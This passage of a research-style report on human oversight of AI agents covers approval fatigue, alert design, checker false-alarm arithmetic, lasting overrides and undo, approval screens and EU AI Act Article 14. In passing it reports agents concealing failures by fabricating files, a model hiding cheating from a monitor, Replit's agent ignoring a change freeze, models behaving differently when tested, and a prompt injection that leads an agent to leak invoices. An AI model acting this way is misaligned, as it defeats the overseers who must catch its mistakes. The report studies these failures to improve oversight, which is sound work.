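- **The effect of stakes.** Sensible users should spend longer on a request to delete a database than on one to fix a spelling mistake. If they approve both equally quickly, they probably aren't reading them.
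- **Harm over time.** If users approve more as they gain experience and no more harmful actions get through, their trust is probably justified.

Anthropic has some data of the third kind from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that staff intervened less because the agent needed less help. But a model judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have missed the same hidden mistakes as the staff.

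The experiment with planted commands suggests that people are complacent about individual permission requests. It is less clear whether experienced users who turn the requests off are careless, because they may be checking the finished work instead. Nobody has reported how many planted mistakes they catch when they do this.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in two ways. Within a session, people tire and stop reading. Over months, they get less practice at the work itself and become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well. The second point extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators, although the skill at risk here is judgement more than manual control.

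They also describe a feedback loop that could make agents harder to oversee:

1. A tired or out-of-practice person approves an agent's work without examining it.
2. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and uses it to train or evaluate the agent.
3. Training then favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. People examine this kind of output even less closely, and their approvals become less informative still.

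This could happen without the developer intending it, whenever approval is easier to measure than good work. In a worse version, the agent learns which kinds of failure people tend to miss and limits its failures to those.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its parts varies a good deal.

| Link | Evidence from people using agents | Evidence from other settings |
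|---|---|---|
| People examine requests less as they approve more of them | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests | Long-standing research on vigilance and repeated alerts |
| People lose the skills they need to judge the work | Developers say they understand agent-written code less well, but nobody has measured a lasting loss of skill | Studies of critical thinking and of people who write essays with AI |
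| Careless approvals become training signals | No direct measurement | Developers commonly train models on human feedback |
| Training makes the output easier to approve without thought | No direct measurement | People prefer chatbots that agree with them |
| Agents learn which failures people miss | No direct measurement | Agents in experiments have concealed failures, for example by fabricating files |

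Researchers have measured only the first link well, and what they measured was fatigue. The testers might have done as well as ever the next morning. To show that oversight causes a more lasting decline, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test them without the agent. The essay study recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote with AI, but they were not supervising an agent, and a difference in brain activity does not by itself show a loss of skill.

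The interviews with developers are also less independent support than they may seem, because Passi worked on them, on the laboratory fieldwork and on the paper that makes the argument about degradation.

The later links in the loop are plausible, since the model in OpenAI's cheating experiment learned to keep its cheating out of its written reasoning. But the monitor in that experiment was another model, not a tired person. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are increasingly replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and they take this as a reason to doubt that human feedback can correct the problem. This shift would also weaken the loop, though, because fewer careless human approvals would reach the training data.

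### Will people adapt?

One objection is that these effects are modest and temporary. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so perhaps they will learn how to supervise agents.

Mitchell and colleagues give three answers. First, an agent acts, so the user has to follow a plan with many steps as it unfolds, whereas a search engine returns a page to evaluate. Second, people already report that they struggle to stay attentive and that their thinking is getting worse, which is consistent with the essay study. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adjust, and some improvements in reasoning make certain failures more common.

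The first answer is the strongest, because a bad search result has no effect until someone uses it. The second does not really address the objection, which accepts that people have difficulties now and predicts that they will fade. How people use agents gives the third some support. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. But the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds, so most people were not facing a new kind of task every month.

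People also show signs of adapting usefully to agents' failures. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, no longer trusts the agent's summary and checks the actual changes before accepting them.

But the same people rated failures they had experienced as 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than did people who thought the failure plausible but had never experienced it. They may have learned how to repair the damage, or just got used to the failures. They were surveyed only once, so the results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

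People have also found ways to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

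## What should an AI agent show, when should it alert, and how should a person overrule it?

An AI agent should mark each change it makes where people will see the effect, interrupt them only when they need to know something, and let them stop one of its functions without losing the others. Researchers have tested parts of this design with agents, mainly screens that help people decide whether to approve an action. Overrides that last and undo that works reliably are still mostly proposals.

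### A setting that keeps changing back

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to keep its database server from running out of memory. When memory use is high, the agent lowers the connection limit, which caps how many programs can use the database at once. At 14:00 the memory monitor freezes at 95 percent, but actual use soon falls to 50 percent. At 14:30 a sale begins, customers start seeing errors, and an engineer raises the limit from 200 to 400.

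Every five minutes, the agent reads 95 percent and has a reason to undo the engineer's change. The table compares a silent version of this agent with a redesigned one. The last column shows whether each new element has been tested with AI agents, tested elsewhere (such as in aircraft or control rooms), or only proposed, though a tested element did not necessarily work well.

| Moment | Silent design | Redesign | Evidence for the new element |
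|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | The settings page does not mention the agent | The page shows that the agent can change this limit, and when | Only proposed |
| 14:35, the agent reads the monitor | It treats 95% as current | It compares a second source and pauses if the two disagree | Tested elsewhere |
| That check fails, and the agent lowers the limit to 200 | Nothing marks the change | A note beside the limit shows the old value, the time and the reading | Tested elsewhere |
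| 14:40, the engineer sets 400 again | The agent reverses this and every later attempt | The agent has used its one correction and must ask | Tested elsewhere |
| Customers' errors multiply | Twelve alarms, none about the agent | One alert names the conflict and the next step | Tested elsewhere |
| 14:50, the monitor still reads 95% | The agent deletes customers' saved baskets to free memory | The agent asks first, and the request shows that no copy exists | Tested with agents |
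| The engineer overrules the agent | The only switch turns off the whole agent, including its backups | One button keeps the engineer's value and cancels the agent's pending changes to it | Only proposed |
| The engineer repairs the damage | Restoring the morning's settings file erases a colleague's later change | Undo restores one line and flags any conflict | Tested with agents' tools |

The comparison at 14:35 would prevent most of the trouble, just as comparing two sensors would have kept MCAS from activating. The later steps matter because such checks can fail. If the second source draws on the same frozen feed, the readings will agree and the agent will continue.

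### What to show

An engineer who knows that an agent manages the connection limit will suspect the agent the first time their change is reversed, while one who doesn't know may think they forgot to save it or blame a colleague. Disclosing the agent's role takes very little effort, but the case for it comes from accidents and complaints, not experiments with agents. The disclosure should appear on the settings page, because few people will remember a sentence in a manual during a sale.

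The note about each correction should also appear beside the limit. The nuclear control-room experiments suggest that it would work better there than in an activity log that the engineer has to open.

The note should also come from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own summary. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use a web-browsing agent. One participant who was ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

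Anthropic applies this idea to the automated check in Claude Code. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's engineers removed the explanations so that they could not sway the checker toward a bad decision. When the engineers restored both the explanations and the tool output, the checker did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overreached. The test involved agents, but the checker was a model rather than a person.

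A record of commands may show only that an instruction was sent, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island, so the software should read the setting back after each change. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built an interface that displays the values the user wants alongside the facts the agent must leave alone and what the applications currently show. A separate model checks fresh screen images before the interface marks a task as complete. If someone else changes a value during the run, the interface shows a conflict instead of overwriting the new value. That would have stopped the first reversal on the shop's server.

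In a study with 37 people, users felt more able to recover from problems and trusted the agent more with this interface than with a chat interface. The researchers replayed the same agent behaviour in both conditions, so the study measured people's impressions and not whether they recovered from more errors. The higher trust is also hard to interpret, because the agent was no more reliable with this interface.

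Showing the age of a reading may not help by itself, as Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment suggested. The engineer cannot tell from "Reading from 14:00" whether the reading still holds, but can see the consequence in "Reading too old to use, agent paused".

### When to interrupt

Aircraft designers have already had to decide which events deserve an interruption. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a US rule for large aircraft that took effect in January 2011, sorts alerts into three ranks:

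- **Warning** (red): the crew must know immediately and act immediately.
- **Caution** (amber or yellow): the crew must know immediately and act afterwards.
- **Advisory** (any colour except red or green): the crew must know, and may have to act later.

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Every alert must help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, even when several alerts appear together.

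On the shop's server, an agent deleting customer data without permission calls for a warning. An agent that has paused because its readings disagree calls for a caution, since nobody is now protecting the server's memory. A single correction within the agent's limits needs only an advisory, and a routine backup needs no alert.

The rule also requires designers to prevent unnecessary alerts and to give the crew a way to silence an alert caused by a fault in the alerting system. The crew must not be able to silence an alert by accident or out of habit, and the display must make it obvious that they have silenced one. The "Always Allow" button that many people press to get rid of an agent's permission requests does not meet the requirement about habit.

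The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the guidance that accompanies the rule, recommends combining alerts that follow from one problem into a single higher-level alert and directing the crew to the right checklist. It also advises designers to consider whether one failure could disable both a system and its alert. The FAA based this non-mandatory guidance on experience with aircraft, not on a single set of experiments. The guidance does call for manufacturers to test alerts alone and in combination, with pilots of varied backgrounds.

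The US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013) advises that each message give a general heading, the specific part or location, and what is wrong with it. The server's alert could read "Database agent: memory monitor: no new reading since 14:00", followed by "Restart the monitor. The agent will not change the connection limit until you do."

Confidently naming the wrong cause may be worse than raising a dozen separate alarms. If the software cannot determine why the readings disagree, it should report the disagreement and suggest a step that is safe whatever the cause, such as keeping the engineer's value and checking the memory directly.

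### The arithmetic of false alarms

When harmful actions are rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 2 are harmful. The checker catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones:

- real alerts: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false alerts: 998 × 0.05 = 49.9
- share that are real: 1.8 / (1.8 + 49.9) ≈ 3.5 percent

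The engineer gets about 52 alerts and can safely dismiss nearly all of them, so they learn to dismiss the next one. A checker that caught every harmful action would barely help, because the share of real alerts would rise only to about 3.9 percent. If the checker wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of harmless actions, the engineer would get about 7 alerts, and about 27 percent of them would be real.

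Reducing false alarms usually means missing more harm, as Anthropic's checker illustrates. Its fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of overreaching ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first stage flags. Together, the two stages wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of overreaching ones.

The next table applies several checkers' error rates to the same 1,000 actions. The last row comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from.

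| Checker | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alerts per 1,000 actions | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with many false alarms | 90% | 5% | 52 | 3.5% |
| Example with few false alarms | 90% | 0.5% | 7 | 27% |
| Anthropic, first stage only | 93% | 8.5% | 87 | 2% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 6 | 29% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 89% | 4% | 43 | 4% |

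When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor, 95.5 percent of its alerts were correct, but half of the test cases were harmful. If only 2 in 1,000 actions were harmful, about 24 out of 25 alerts from the same monitor would be wrong. Anyone choosing a monitor should therefore ask how common harmful actions were in its test.

Anthropic's miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so it is uncertain. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a considerably higher rate, partly because the checker did not examine some edits to files. The evaluators used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so the checker would probably perform better in everyday use.

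The burden of a false alarm also depends on who has to handle it. When Anthropic's checker blocks an action, the agent normally receives the refusal and looks for a safer method. The user hears about it only if the agent asks them, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most false alarms therefore make the agent try again without interrupting the user. This makes a cautious checker much easier to tolerate, provided the agent doesn't respond by finding a less obvious way to take the blocked action.

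### An override that lasts

An engineer needs a simple override while customers are seeing failures. A button beside the connection limit, labelled "Keep 400", describes what will happen. The silent design has only a switch for the whole agent, so the engineer must give up the backups to regain control of one setting, much as the 737 MAX crews had to give up their electric trim.

The override must also work when the system is under load. If "stop" is only a chat message, the agent may read it late, misunderstand it or ignore it. The software around the model should enforce the override by withdrawing the agent's permission to change that setting. That software should not run on the database server, because people are most likely to need the override when that server has stopped responding.

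After the engineer presses the button, the override should stay in force until a person releases it. Restarting the agent or starting a second one must not cancel it. But the engineer may forget about the override, and next month the server may really run out of memory. NHTSA dealt with a similar problem by requiring stability control to come back on the next time the car starts. That would be a poor rule for a server that restarts itself after a fault. A visible label and a daily reminder would be safer.

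Work already under way is harder to handle. When the engineer presses the button, the agent may have scheduled another change for 15:00 or passed the job to a second agent. The override has to cancel any such work and list the changes that have already taken effect. Stopping instantly can also leave the shop with two sets of rules if the agent has changed only two of five servers. The agent should start nothing new, then let the engineer choose whether to finish the other three or reverse the first two.

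The engineer also needs to know who controls what afterwards. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, recommends clear signals of when and why control passes between person and machine. Here, the signal could read, "You control the connection limit. The agent is still running backups."

A veto is a weaker alternative. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a prototype assistant for air traffic controllers who run a tower remotely. It can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. This saves effort on routine work, but it means that no response counts as consent. An engineer who is busy with a sale could easily miss a notice that the agent will delete the baskets in 60 seconds.

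The reasons for all these features come from accidents, incidents with agents, and general research on automation. They are good reasons, but they don't show how quickly an engineer would find the button or whether the engineer would remember to release it.

### Limits, consent and undo

The redesigned agent may lower the limit once after each change by a person, and never below 200. As in the redesign of MCAS, the restriction applies to the total effect as well as to each step. It should be built into the agent's permissions rather than given as an instruction, which an agent can misread or ignore. However, if the memory reading is right and one correction is not enough, the server could fail while the agent waits for an answer. The right restriction depends on which mistake would do more harm.

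An agent should get consent before taking an action that nobody can reverse. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how hard they are to recover from. The lowest class includes reading data, and the highest includes sending content to outsiders. By default, the software puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the highest class and asks for approval for actions in the top three.

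They replayed recorded runs to see when this system would have asked. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the responsible action. The system would have asked before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have asked in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, nine more in total than the simpler rule.

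Deciding what counts as reversible is also hard. When one author reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI's help, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft.

Waghmare and Sufi consider an undo exact only if someone saved the full earlier state, the person or agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a sent email fails the last condition.

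Restoring even a perfect backup can erase later work. If a colleague changed another line of the server's settings file at 14:20 and the engineer then restores the whole file from the morning, the colleague's change disappears. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with small text files, where restoring a saved copy brought back the original exactly but erased later edits. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, kept later edits to paragraphs the agent hadn't changed and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

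Other effects allow only compensation, such as a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a rollback that returns the agent to a checkpoint and then compensates for whatever it has already done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to undo effects outside the agent were even rarer. An agent should therefore show whether an action is reversible before taking it, as Yang and colleagues' interface does, rather than offer a general "undo" button that works only some of the time.

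### Better approval screens, and what they cost

A request for consent can be accurate and still hide what the user needs to know. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks normal because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

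The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
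| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The fullest screen cut harmful approvals by more than half but doubled the time per decision. Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. Also stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but the estimate ranged from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people did no better with a statement of the combined effect than with the log.

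These drawbacks grow quickly when harm is rare. Suppose people perform as they did in the study, but only 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful. Replacing the short description with the fullest screen would add almost five hours per 1,000 requests, prevent about 0.6 harmful approvals, and lead people to refuse about 59 more harmless requests. People would probably also pay less attention than the volunteers, for whom half the requests were harmful. The screen makes sense for deleting the shop's baskets, but not for every command the agent runs.

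Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a different display, for checking an agent's answer after the agent has finished. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged some answers with this display and some with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. They found errors faster with the new display (230 seconds on average, compared with 271), but their overall accuracy barely changed (77 percent, compared with 73 percent).

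When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6). The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements caused this. The marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so an error in that reasoning could put a check mark beside an unmet requirement. The study had only 12 participants, so all of these differences are uncertain, but the result is another reason not to base a display on the agent's account of its work.

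The timing of a check matters as well. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. In one version people checked the work only at the end, while in the other the agent also stopped at a few earlier points, which a model had chosen to minimise the total time.

The extra stops cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The stops saved about 29 percent of the time when the agent made its mistake early, because it had less work to redo, but added 4.5 percent when the mistake came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the stops would save less time with an agent that rarely fails. They could still be worthwhile just before an irreversible step.

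### Friction, planted errors and rest

Mitchell and colleagues list a broader set of measures to keep supervisors alert and skilled, some for the companies that build agents and others for the organisations that use them.

| Measure | In the server example | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The engineer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation | Tested elsewhere | Time, and people dislike it |
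| Batch review | The agent shows a group of related changes together | Partly tested with agents | Some changes may already have taken effect |
| Planted errors | The company inserts a fake dangerous request to see if the engineer refuses it | Tested with agents as a measurement, not as a remedy | Surveillance and extra interruptions |
| Rotation | Engineers alternate between supervising the agent and doing the work themselves | Only proposed for agents | Staff time and handovers |

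Friction has the clearest experimental support, from Buçinca and colleagues' work on AI advice. Applying it to every request would be a mistake, because an engineer who has to justify 50 routine commands will soon type anything that dismisses the dialog box.

Batch review fits the habits of Claude Code users, who reject whole plans far more often than single permission requests. Zhou and colleagues' extra stops are also a form of batch review. But reviewing a batch afterwards is safe only if every change in it can be reversed.

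Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers could use the results to judge staff, and that a measure can stop being useful once people work towards it. Engineers might learn to recognise planted errors instead of looking for real problems. But planting errors regularly would make bad requests less rare, and people seem to check more carefully when they expect more errors. Nobody has shown that planting errors regularly helps people detect real ones.

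Rotation could relieve fatigue, and it could preserve skill if people spend some of their time working without the agent. But it isn't possible in a shop with only one engineer, and elsewhere each new supervisor has to learn the current state of the system, as Bainbridge's plant operators did by arriving before their shift.

Two of the measures are Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other looks for signs that an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor tires. Both are untested and require the employer to keep detailed records of how people work.

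Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools can solve the problem, but they argue that no screen can cure the fatigue of a long session. To reduce that fatigue, Anthropic gives people far fewer requests. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than under the previous default.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the comparison was not randomised, and a model graded the harm.

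When an agent interrupts people less often, they have more attention for the decisions that remain but know less about what it has been doing. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

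## Should AI agents be held to these principles, and who should be responsible?

There is a good case for requiring an AI agent to show its actions, alert its user and give way when the user overrules it, wherever a person has to catch mistakes that could do serious harm. People disagree more about how much such rules would achieve and who should be responsible when supervision fails. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule, but its oversight duties do not start until December 2027 and will not cover every agent.

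### The same standard as aircraft

Pilots' associations make the most direct case for strict rules. In a joint paper published in December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA argue that AI in aircraft should offer the pilot options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot would choose an option, start the action and be able to override any automation that acts on the AI's output. They also argue that calling a system AI should not lower the standard it has to meet.

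That last argument applies well to agents, because users cannot add a missing log or stop control themselves and depend on the developer to provide it. The MCAS case showed that a manufacturer can have commercial reasons to tell operators less. A rule would at least impose the same costs on competing developers.

The demand that AI only offer options is harder to apply, because software that only lists options is not really an agent. Even in aviation, it would rule out an AI version of Auto-GCAS, which saves pilots by acting without waiting for them. The associations also have an interest in keeping pilots in charge. Another of their papers, the European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, describes the airline pilot as the system's "safety conscience". The associations may be right, but they argue more from professional experience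 than from experiments.

Aviation regulators don't treat every system alike. Their approach addresses another possible objection, that a uniform rule would burden an agent that fixes spelling as much as one that deletes databases. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the effort of proving safety to grow with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need its own approval.

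### Time, training and authority

Others accept the principles but think a good interface achieves little unless employers also give supervisors time, training and authority. For example, Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers had formal authority to overrule it, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so, according to *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor.

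Companies use AI agents to save people time, and paying someone to supervise the agents properly offsets some of that saving. Employers may object to this cost, but those who will not pay for supervision should not count it as a safeguard.

The researcher Ben Green takes the criticism further. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued as follows:

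1. People mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice and sometimes overrule good advice.
2. The policies nevertheless let an agency present an algorithm as safe because a person has the final say.
3. Agencies can therefore adopt flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have had to fix or reject, and the responsibility shifts to front-line staff.

Green argues that a rule requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed system. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could review that case before the agency went ahead.

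EU data protection law restricts certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. Regulators expect the review to be meaningful, but someone has to check that it is.

Green's argument shows that oversight can give false reassurance, but not that people would be safer without it. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, a minority of testers refused the dangerous one. A company that lists human approval among its safeguards should have to show that it works by reporting how often its reviewers catch planted errors. If they catch as few as those testers did, approval cannot be the main safeguard.

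### When the nearest person takes the blame

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, in which operators' errors drew attention away from the design of the systems they used.

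A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and was not blameless, but the NTSB also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

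Permission requests could put users of AI agents in a similar position. After an agent deletes a database, the log may record that the user clicked "approve", but not that they had already answered 50 requests or that the screen left out what the command would do. The request would have moved responsibility to the user without making the action much safer.

The World Economic Forum's article on air taxis, *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), points out that people can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. ECA and IFALPA therefore want the people who remain accountable to keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. They also warn that if pilots and AI share decisions, unclear liability may lead people to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome.

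### Safety that does not depend on a supervisor

A different objection is that people cannot keep up with agents, however good the display or the training. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If it handles 40 and each takes a minute to check, checking takes two-thirds of every hour. Reviewing general patterns later is quicker, but by then the agent may have sent unpublished results to a journalist.

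More capable agents can be harder to supervise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum essay, argues that people trust automation more when it is accurate, and that people who trust it more are less likely to detect its failures.

People who take this view would depend on reliable systems, narrow permissions and automated checks. The sensor comparison that Boeing added to the 737 MAX supports their view, and so does Anthropic's automated check, which caught far more of the planted commands than people did.

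Baum and colleagues propose redistributing human effort. They start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which gives the supervisor five tasks: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Because agents make monitoring the least practical of these, they would put more work into the others. Before the agent starts, the person writes down its rules, the values it should respect and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and revises the instructions.

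Instructions only work if the agent follows them, and Replit's agent ignored an explicit freeze on changes. Permissions are more dependable, but narrow ones make an agent less useful, and someone still has to set them. Automated checks miss some harmful actions, and people then need to find out what happened and undo what they can. Limits and checks should reduce how often a person has to step in, but people will still need a clear record and a working override.

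### Agents that need less watching

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Some people expect better alignment to make close oversight unnecessary. A well-aligned agent would ask before deleting anything important, admit its mistakes and stop when told to. Managers supervise experienced employees less closely than new ones, and perhaps people will treat agents the same way.

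Developers have to establish that an agent is well aligned, and they do that largely by testing and monitoring it. Some models can detect a test and behave differently during it, which makes good results harder to interpret.

Even a perfectly aligned agent can also cause harm if its information is wrong. In the online shop example, such an agent could still lower the connection limit because of a frozen memory reading and cause an outage. If failures become rarer, people will probably get worse at noticing the ones that remain.

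Better alignment would still help a great deal, because an agent that reported its actions honestly would be easier to supervise, and one that made fewer mistakes would need fewer interruptions. These are predictions about future agents, so they may justify relaxing the rules later, if there is good evidence, but they don't justify leaving out an override now.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out the human oversight required for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The table compares each clause with the human-factors principles.

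| Clause | Requirement | Related principle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools | Showing | How to measure "effectively" |
| 2 | Oversight aims to reduce risks, especially those that other safeguards leave | Limits as well as supervision | How much risk people can be expected to catch |
| 3 | Measures match the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer | Responsibility | How much the provider may leave to the deployer |
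| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Showing | Whether the system must alert them |
| 4(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Avoiding over-reliance | Whether awareness changes what they do |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Showing | Whether an agent's explanation is true |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Overriding | Whether the override lasts |
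| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Overriding | Whether they can stop one function and keep the rest |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, two competent people verify a match before anyone acts on it | Independent checking | Whether both make the same mistake |

The fourth clause applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the fifth has exceptions for police and border authorities.

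Article 14 does fairly well at ensuring that people can see what a system is doing and override it, but it does not explicitly require an alert. A provider could argue that a log meets clause 4(a), although people rarely find anomalies in a log they have no reason to open. If Article 14 had applied to MCAS, the system's partial overrides would have met much of clauses 4(d) and 4(e), but they could leave the aircraft in an unsafe state. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could hardly have understood its limits.

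The AI Act's clause on automation bias looks weakest. In the experiment on automated advice, reminders to check the display did not improve accuracy. A legal paper, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many cases each person handles.

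Article 26 partly fills this gap. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

The Commission's draft guidelines also address part of Green's concern. Under the draft, involving a human has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so a provider could not avoid the rules by adding someone to click "approve".

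### Which agents, and from when?

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

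The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. This is a fair reason, since a company cannot easily provide "effective" oversight before anyone has specified what that means. But the amendment also weakened a duty that matters to supervisors. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them learn about it.

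The Act does not define "AI agent", but the Commission confirmed in 2026 that the Act covers agents (law firm ECIJA, 2026, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said agents fall "mainly" under the rules for general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). But Article 14 applies only to agents that also count as high-risk.

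Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends partly on how its provider describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent sold as suitable for almost any task would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses. A company that advertised an agent for "all your office work", including sorting job applications, could not avoid the duties for high-risk systems just by forbidding its use in hiring in the terms of service. If the company consistently limited the agent to writing software, it probably could avoid them, even though a coding agent can delete a customer database.

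The guidelines would also stop a provider from dividing a system into parts to escape the rules. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that if several agents supply information to a system that makes a decision, they all count as one system. But the guidelines are not binding, and the final interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice.

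### What the aviation regulator and the Singapore Consensus add

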